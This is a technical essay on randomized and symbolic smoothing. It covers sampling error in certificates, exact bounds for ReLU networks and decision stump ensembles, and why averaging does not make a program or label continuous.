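Suppose that under noise a program returns 1,000,000 with probability 0.00001 and 0 otherwise. Its average is 10, but an estimate from 1,000 samples would be 0 about 99% of the time. Reducing the standard error to 1 would take about ten million samples. If the program returned a label instead, the rare event would change a class probability by only 0.00001. At a class probability of 0.9, that changes the certified radius by about 0.00006σ.

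When estimating a class probability, each sample counts as 0 or 1, so the standard error after n samples is at most 0.5/√n, whatever the program does. For numbers between 0 and M, the corresponding limit grows with M. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of a sample average, gives

$$M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}},$$

where α is now the permitted error rate. With M = 1,000,000, n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, this is about 5,900, which is useless for an average of 10. If M is unknown, no number of samples gives any limit, because an event too rare to appear could have an arbitrarily large output.

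Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama rejected sampling in 2010 because it might miss executions that strongly influence the average. This objection mostly doesn't apply to labels, because an execution influences a class probability only in proportion to how likely it is. Rare events still matter at large radii, since a competing label with probability 0.00001 limits the certified radius to 4.26σ, and ruling out such a label requires a large sample.

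One can also certify a program that returns a number by using the median of its noisy outputs instead of their average. For any threshold t, "the output is at most t" is a yes-or-no answer, so the bounds on how fast a class probability can change apply to it. Applying them to every t shows that, after a shift of length ‖δ‖, the new median lies between two percentiles of the old outputs, at the levels

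$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right)\quad\text{and}\quad\Phi\!\left(\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right).$$

For a shift of length σ, these are the 16th and 84th percentiles. In the rare-event example, the median stays at 0 for every shift shorter than 4.26σ, while a shift of σ could raise the average from 10 to about 550. The median is stable because rare outcomes do not affect it, so it is a poor choice when those outcomes are the main concern.

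### A neural network as a branching program

Many neural networks are built from ReLUs, units that return their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The 2010 algorithm computed an average half the correct size for this same one-line program. A ReLU network alternates weighted sums with these branches, and a classifier then compares the final scores. The 2011 interpreter's language allows linear assignments and linear tests, so it can express the whole classifier.

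If the program returns 1 for "panda" and 0 otherwise, the interval that Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama proved sound contains the class probability of "panda". The radius theorem needs only a lower bound on this probability, so combining the two results would give a certificate without sampling error. This is an inference from the two theorems, and neither group proposed it.

In practice, the interval would usually be too wide. Comparing two scores can amount to the test x₁ > x₂, for which the interpreter returns only the interval from 0 to 1. Merging paths can also loosen the bounds. A network with six layers of 50 ReLUs has 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) possible combinations of branch outcomes, and although many of these cannot occur, the interpreter would have to merge nearly all the rest.

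In *Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks*, Kofnov, Kapla and colleagues (2025) avoid merging by handling each linear region of a ReLU network separately. They bound the density of the noisy input above and below by polynomials, which they can integrate exactly over each region. They note that the number of regions can grow as the width of the largest layer raised to the power of the number of inputs times the number of layers, so their examples are small, such as a three-layer, 12-neuron network that classifies irises from two measurements. In their experiments, some simulation estimates fell outside the guaranteed bounds even with many samples.

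*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) takes another approach, which cuts the input space into boxes. The algorithm starts with one box that contains every input. For each box, it computes limits on the network's scores that hold throughout the box. If these limits prove that the label is always A, the algorithm adds the box's probability to the lower bound on A's class probability. If they prove that the label is never A, it subtracts the box's probability from the upper bound. Otherwise it cuts the box in two and repeats the check on each half, taking the most probable boxes first.

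The test x₁ > x₂ shows how cutting helps. For the input (1, 0) with σ = 1, cutting both coordinates at 0.5 gives four boxes. In one box x₁ is always larger, in another x₂ is always larger, and the other two are undecided. We can then cut the upper undecided box at 1 and the lower one at 0, again along both coordinates.

| Boxes | Lower bound | Upper bound | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole plane | 0 | 1 | None |
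| After the first cuts | 0.48 | 0.90 | None |
| After the second cuts | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.33 |
| In the limit | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

These bounds are certain apart from rounding errors, which Boetius and colleagues do not address. Computing such probabilities for neural networks is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, a problem with no known polynomial-time algorithm. However, Boetius and colleagues point out that this does not determine which networks an algorithm can handle in practice. In one case study of networks for aircraft collision avoidance, their algorithm took 21 seconds on average, while an earlier one took 33 minutes.

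*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) uses sampled inputs to place the cuts near the boundary between safe and unsafe outputs. Li, Chen and colleagues tested nine collision-avoidance networks, each with five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons. After 47 to 386 seconds, between 1.5% and 7.6% of the probability remained undecided. For one network, the probability of a safe output lay between 0.913 and 0.979. By the radius theorem, the lower bound gives a certified radius of 1.36 standard deviations of the noise, and further cutting could raise this to at most 2.04.

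Random sampling would be more precise here. With 100,000 runs and an error rate of 0.001, the lower bound on a probability near 0.95 would typically be only about 0.2 percentage points too low. The box method also becomes less precise quickly as the number of inputs grows. On a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, Li and colleagues left between 8% and 65% of the probability undecided, although their search stopped at larger boxes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, and cutting each one once would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes. These symbolic methods therefore cannot replace sampling for large image classifiers.

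### Classifiers that can be smoothed exactly

Exact smoothing is much easier when every branch tests a single input variable. A decision tree applies a series of tests such as "x₁ > 0.5" and returns the label at the leaf it reaches. The inputs that reach each leaf form a box, whose probability has an exact formula, and adding the probabilities of the leaves labeled A gives the exact probability of class A. The 2011 interpreter would compute the same number if its limit on boxes were large enough to keep every leaf separate.

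Lee and colleagues calculated exact class probabilities for trees with yes-or-no inputs. Starting from the leaves, they average the results of the two branches at each question, weighted by the probability that noise sends the input each way. They also require each input to appear in at most one question, so changing an input alters the weights at only that question. This lets them find the worst change to any given number of inputs exactly. They tested the method on molecules described by 1,024 yes-or-no features. With one changed feature, the guaranteed class probability differed by 0.36 on average from the one that ignores the tree's structure. This large gain comes from using knowledge of how the classifier works, which the certificate for networks cannot do.

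Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles*, smooth hundreds of small trees together. A decision stump is a tree with one question. It compares one input with a threshold and returns one of two numbers between 0 and 1. The ensemble averages the numbers from all its stumps and returns label 1 if the average exceeds one half, and label 0 otherwise. The algorithm has four steps:

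1. Add together all stumps that test the same input, which gives a staircase function of that input.
2. Compute the probability that the noisy input falls on each step of the staircase.
3. Go through the inputs one by one, keeping a table of the probability of every possible running total.
4. Add the probabilities of all final totals that lead to label 1.

The third step relies on the noise being independent across inputs. The number of possible totals could still grow exponentially, so Horváth and colleagues round the stumps' outputs to a grid, typically of 100 values. With M stumps, this leaves only about 100 × M possible totals. The resulting probabilities are exact for the rounded ensemble.

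The two-input program is itself an ensemble of two stumps. One returns 1 if x₁ > 0, and the other returns 1 if x₂ > 0. Their average exceeds one half only if both return 1. At (1, 1) with σ = 1, each stump returns 1 with probability 0.841. The total is therefore 0 with probability 0.025, 1 with probability 0.267, and 2 with probability 0.708, so the class probability of "inside" is 0.708. Grouping the stumps by input also avoids an error in the 2010 algorithm, which treats the tests x > 0 and x > 1 as independent although both depend on x.

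Horváth and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. It reached 89.6% certified accuracy at radius 0.8 when telling 2s from 6s, compared with 23.0% for the best earlier method for stump ensembles. Certifying about 2,000 images took 1.2 seconds in total. The comparison somewhat favours smoothing because the earlier method certifies an ensemble that runs without smoothing, and the two ensembles were also trained differently.

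Removing the sampling error makes larger certified radii possible. With σ = 0.25, a certificate from 100,000 samples cannot exceed a radius of 0.95, but the exact calculation certified 86.3% of the images at radius 1 and 73.0% at radius 1.5. It certified none at radius 2, probably because of rounding. That radius requires a class probability of about 1 − 6 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is barely distinguishable from 1 in ordinary computer arithmetic.

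The exact probabilities also improve training. On a breast cancer dataset with σ = 1, Horváth and colleagues chose the stumps' thresholds and outputs using the exact distribution of the noise and reached a certified accuracy of 86.1% at radius 0.5. Training on randomly drawn noisy data gave 75.2%, and training on the original data gave 25.5%.

The method can handle tables that mix numbers and categories. It smooths only the numerical inputs, then shifts the distribution of totals by the largest effect that changing a given number of categories could have. On a census dataset, with the two classes weighted equally, 61.7% of records were labeled correctly and would keep that label under any change to one category, even combined with a numerical change of length 0.25.

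Horváth and colleagues also extend the calculation to ensembles of larger trees, if no two trees use the same input. When trees share inputs, their outputs depend on one another and the table of running totals no longer works. One hundred trees with eight leaves each have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of leaves, as many as there are branch combinations in the collision-avoidance network. Horváth and colleagues expect this limitation to matter little, because earlier work found such ensembles more sensitive to small changes than stump ensembles. But a stump ensemble is a simple model, and their image tests only involve telling two kinds of object apart.

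Exact smoothing of decision stumps calculates probabilities from the model's structure, as smooth interpretation does. It then uses those probabilities to certify a label, which is the purpose of randomized smoothing.

| | Tuning a program | Certifying a neural network | Certifying a stump ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input that receives noise | Parameters | Data, such as pixels | Numerical data |
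| Output averaged | A numerical error | 1 for a given label, 0 otherwise | 1 for a given label, 0 otherwise |
| Computation | Approximate symbolic execution, or sampling | Sampling | Exact table of totals |
| Guarantee | None from the 2010 algorithm | Certified radius, with a chosen error rate | Certified radius, without sampling error |
| Object used afterwards | Original program with the new parameters | Smoothed classifier | Smoothed ensemble |

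## Whether smoothing supplies continuity where none exists

If a program's outputs span a range M, the slope of its exact Gaussian average never exceeds 0.40M/σ, and the average has derivatives of every order at every input. A device that acts on this average therefore responds gradually, whatever branches its code contains. In the two-input program, raising x₁ from −0.001 to 0.001 with x₂ fixed at 1 lowers the original output by 2, but lowers the average with σ = 1 by only about 0.0013. Parnas wanted small changes of input to cause "correspondingly small" changes of output. The averaged device satisfies this requirement, and the engineer sets the bound on the slope by choosing σ.

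The code inside the device still jumps, but the device can be treated as continuous when only its averaged output matters. Engineers treat an electric current as continuous for the same reason, although it consists of separate electrons. The averaged output can also be useful in itself. *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2022) uses the same slope bound for numerical forecasts, where the mean of several outputs is also a forecast.

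This is a good argument for calling the device continuous, but it does not make the original program continuous. Few of the systems described so far output an exact average.

### No continuous function stays close to a jump

Let f be the original program and g any continuous function. Suppose f jumps by J at a point p, so that some inputs arbitrarily close to p give outputs near a, others give outputs near b, and a and b differ by J. Close to p, g is almost equal to g(p). Its errors at the two kinds of input are therefore close to |a − g(p)| and |b − g(p)|, and

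$$|a-g(p)|+|b-g(p)|\;\ge\;|a-b|\;=\;J .$$

At least one of these errors is J/2 or more. In the two-input program J is 2, so every continuous function has errors near the edge that are at least 1 or arbitrarily close to 1. This applies to S-shaped curves, functions trained to imitate the program, and the Gaussian average with any σ.

The Gaussian average has a larger worst-case error than this minimum. Just inside the corner at (0, 0), the program returns −2 and the average is close to −0.5, so the error is about 1.5 for every σ. The constant function −1 achieves the minimum because it is off by exactly 1 everywhere, but it is useless. Worst-case error is therefore a poor way to compare smooth replacements. Reducing σ narrows the region where the error is large. For a single step, the average differs from the original by more than 1% of the jump only within 2.33σ of the threshold.

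Demillo and Lipton observed that a continuous function could match a program's output exactly at every input, because a computer can store only separate numbers. But the function would have to be extremely steep where the output jumps. If two inputs a distance h apart have outputs that differ by J, a function with Lipschitz constant K has an error of at least (J − Kh)/2 at one of them. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, the next number after 1 is 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ larger. If a program's output changes by 2 between these two numbers, a function that matches it at both needs a slope of about 9 × 10¹⁵.

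Although the average is a different function, it retains almost everything about the original. If two bounded programs have the same average for a single σ, they agree everywhere except on a set of zero volume, because Gaussian averaging multiplies each wave in a function's Fourier decomposition by a positive factor and so removes none of them. One could in principle reconstruct the jumps from the smooth curve, but in practice small errors in the average would ruin the reconstruction, because a wave with period 2σ keeps only 0.7% of its height and a wave with period σ keeps about three billionths.

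### Continuous probabilities, jumping labels

For a classifier with two labels, *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing* (2023) writes the smoothed classifier as an average followed by a threshold at one half. The threshold creates a new jump after the average has removed the original one. With σ = 1, moving from (0.54, 0.54) to (0.55, 0.55) raises the class probability of "inside" from 0.498 to 0.502, so the label changes from "outside" to "inside".

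When Salman and colleagues designed their attack, they called the search for adversarial examples of the smoothed label "somewhat ill-behaved" because the last step in computing that label is choosing the largest probability. They attacked the averaged scores instead.

The certificate gives the user a proven minimum distance to the nearest jump, and it does not depend on removing jumps. Smoothing leaves a flat boundary between two labels in place, yet the certified radius is the full distance to it. For neural networks the true distance is usually unknown, but Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier at distances beyond its certified radii and changed the label of some images.

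A system could avoid the jump by reporting the class probabilities instead of a label. But if a car must either brake or not, something has to turn the probabilities into a choice, and that choice must jump somewhere.

Abstaining can at least keep contradictory answers apart. Suppose a system with two labels answers only when one of them has an exact class probability of at least 0.6, and otherwise returns "unsure". Between an input labelled "inside" and one labelled "outside", the class probability of "inside" must fall from at least 0.6 to at most 0.4. Since Φ⁻¹ of this probability has Lipschitz constant 1/σ, the two inputs are at least 0.51σ apart. The output still jumps between a label and "unsure", but never directly from one label to the other. Cohen and colleagues mention that one could prove a version of their theorem with such a margin, to stop an adversary from forcing the procedure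 to abstain.

### Averages over a finite sample

Software that estimates the average by sampling computes

$$\hat f(x)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x+\varepsilon_i).$$

If the noise vectors ε₁, …, εₙ stay the same for every x, the sampled average is the mean of n shifted copies of f. When f returns labels coded as 0 and 1, each copy is a step function, and so is their mean. The sampled average of the two-input program is also a step function. With 100 noise vectors, σ = 1 and x₂ fixed at 1, the noisy x₂ is positive in about 84 of the copies, and each of these drops by 2 at a different value of x₁. The sampled average therefore has about 84 jumps of 0.02 where the original had one jump of 2. Between the jumps its slope is zero, as in the original.

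With enough samples, the jumps may be too small to matter. For a function with a single threshold, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits the error at all inputs at once. With 100,000 noise vectors, the sampled average of a 0-or-1 step stays within 0.0062 of the exact average everywhere, with probability at least 99.9%. Moving the input a distance h then changes the sampled average by at most 0.40h/σ + 0.012.

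That limit does not hold for every base classifier. Someone who knows the noise vectors can construct a classifier that returns A only in tiny regions around the points x + εᵢ. The sampled class probability of A is then 1 at x and drops to 0 a very short distance away, while the exact probability is close to 0 throughout. The procedures of Cohen and colleagues avoid this problem by drawing new noise on each call, but two calls on the same input can then give different results. With 100 copies and a class probability near one half, the two estimates typically differ by several percentage points. The sampled average is therefore not a function of the input, and only its expected value is continuous.

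Averaging a network's continuous scores over fixed noise gives a continuous result. Its slope is the mean of the original slopes at the noisy inputs, so the bound of 0.40/σ need not hold. Salman and colleagues keep the same noise vectors throughout each attack and follow these slopes, which would be zero if the network output only labels. They also tried multiplying each output by its noise vector, which estimates the correct slope even for labels, but this attack was weak, probably because the estimates varied too much.

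Whether the computed average is continuous depends on the method. The 2010 symbolic algorithm can produce jumps when it merges paths, whereas the exact calculation for decision stumps gives class probabilities that are continuous apart from rounding.

Even an exact average can jump if σ depends on the input. For a function that steps from 0 to 1 at x = 0, the average at x = 1 is 0.977 with σ = 0.5 and 0.841 with σ = 1. If a system switches between these values of σ at x = 1, its output jumps by 0.136. *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, which chooses σ separately for each image, therefore proves its certificate only within a ball where σ is constant.

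### What the user runs

A program still has jumps after it is tuned. With the first threshold set to its correct value of 14, the car in Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama's gearbox simulation stays in first gear at a speed of 13.99 and begins to shift at 14. The search added noise to the thresholds, so the error it minimised was smooth in the thresholds. That does not imply that the finished controller responds smoothly to a small change in speed, and a controller that shifts gears has to switch at some speed anyway.

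A low smoothed error gives some information about the original program. Errors in tuning problems are distances, so they are never negative. If the exact average error at some setting is 0.5, at most 5% of the noisy settings around it can have an error of 10 or more, since otherwise the average would be higher. An engineer could use this to choose thresholds that still work when sensors are slightly inaccurate. The 2010 search does not use it this way, because it chooses between its final candidates by their error without noise.

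In randomized smoothing, the answer comes from the smoothed classifier, which Cohen and colleagues stress "is not itself a neural network". If a company certifies a photograph using noisy copies and then, to save time, runs the base network once on the clean photograph, the certificate does not apply to the result. The base network may give a different label to another image within the certified radius, or even to the photograph itself.

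| What the user runs | Response to a small change of input | What smoothing guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned program, or base classifier | Can jump | Nothing |
| Exact average of outputs with range M | Changes by at most 0.40M/σ per unit of distance | The slope bound, at every input |
| Label with the largest exact class probability | Can jump | No change of label within the certified radius |
| Prediction from newly drawn noise | Varies from call to call | A label other than the exact one with probability at most α |

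### Outputs that have no useful mean

Many programs return numbers that have no sensible average. *Proving Programs Robust* (Chaudhuri, Gulwani and colleagues, 2011) includes part of a car's transmission controller that selects third gear below a certain speed and fourth gear above it. At the switching speed, the Gaussian average is 3.5, and no such gear exists. If a program returns memory address 1,000 for half the noisy inputs and 2,000 for the rest, the mean is 1,500, an address that may hold unrelated data. The wheel simulation from 2010 stores its angle as a number between 0 and 2π, so 0.1 and 6.2 are almost the same direction, but their mean, 3.15, is roughly the opposite direction.

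Averaging can fail even when the output can be any number. If half the noisy runs steer an aircraft 30° left around an obstacle and the other half steer it 30° right, the mean steers it straight at the obstacle. The mean of acceptable outputs is guaranteed to be acceptable only if the acceptable outputs form a convex set, with no gaps between them.

Voting avoids these problems because it only requires checking whether two outputs are equal. The most common gear is a real gear, and the most common address is one that the program returned. The radius theorem allows any set of labels, so it also covers gears and addresses. But the vote must treat each complete output as one label. Suppose a program sets three switches and, under noise, always turns on exactly two, with each pair equally likely. Each switch is on in two thirds of the runs, so voting on each switch separately would turn on all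 three, which the program never does.

Voting helps little when outputs rarely repeat. Small changes in road lengths may produce thousands of slightly different shortest routes, none of them common. Chaudhuri and colleagues treat any two different routes as infinitely far apart, so even a one-street difference counts as a complete change. Grouping similar routes would make voting possible, but the certificate would then cover only the group.

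One can also run the program once on a noisy input and use whatever it returns. The output is then always one the program can produce. A shift of the input by δ changes the probability of any outcome by at most

$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\|\delta\|}{2\sigma}\right)-1 ,$$

which is about 0.04 for a shift of 0.1σ. This gives a form of continuity to any program, including one that returns gears or addresses, because the probabilities change gradually even though each result is discrete. The disadvantage is that the device behaves unpredictably. Near the switching speed, the transmission would alternate at random between third and fourth gear.

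### Functions that are already continuous

Chaudhuri and colleagues developed a way to prove from the code that some programs need no smoothing. Their analysis checks that the program has no jumps where its path changes, and that the output along each path is linear with a slope of at most K. These properties give the program Lipschitz constant K. The tool proved a constant of 1 for four sorting algorithms, taking about half a second or less for each. Such a proof applies to the program itself and requires no noise. Smoothing gives a slope bound for any program with bounded outputs, but only for the program's average output under noise. The analysis cannot give the two-input program a constant, because that program has none. But a failed proof does not always mean that a program jumps. The tool rejected one pressure output of the transmission controller, although in the printed code that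 pressure is always 1,000.

The scores of most neural networks are also continuous, so they have no jumps for smoothing to remove. But it is hard to find a useful Lipschitz constant for them. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* notes that computing the exact constant is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm is known and probably none exists. For a 110-layer network trained without noise, multiplying the layers' constants gave 23 billion, while a search for the steepest change near actual images found 235. The smaller number cannot support a certificate, because the search may have missed a steeper change.

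Smoothing with σ = 0.5 gives every class probability a Lipschitz constant of 0.80, whatever the network. If there are two labels and the predicted one has probability 0.99, the constant of 23 billion would guarantee that the label stays the same only within a distance of about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. A constant of 0.80 increases that distance to 0.61, and the stronger Φ⁻¹ result increases it to 1.16.

Training on noisy images also makes the network itself less steep. In the same experiments, the local estimate fell from 235 to 19 after training with σ = 0.5 and to 3.8 with σ = 1. The products of the layer constants remained in the billions, so anyone relying on them would miss this improvement.

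Another approach is to build the network from layers whose constants are known and small. Brau and colleagues show how a single run then gives a certificate. If the scores have Lipschitz constant L and the highest score exceeds the next by m, the label cannot change within a distance of

$$\frac{m}{L\sqrt2}.$$

This guarantee has no sampling error and applies to the network that makes the predictions. However, it restricts the choice of layers and requires a training method that produces large margins. In one network designed this way, the product of the layer constants was 37 and the local estimate was 22, so the product was a reasonable guide.

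This approach is harder to apply to attention, the component that transformers use to combine information from different parts of an input. Brau and colleagues explain that an attention layer has no Lipschitz constant, because it multiplies the input with itself and its slope can grow without limit. Pixel values have fixed limits, so a constant exists for images, but it may be very large. Researchers have designed substitutes for attention that have a constant, but Brau and colleagues know of no certificates for such transformers at radii comparable to those for convolutional networks. Smoothing works with ordinary attention, because its slope bound holds for any base classifier, including a transformer.
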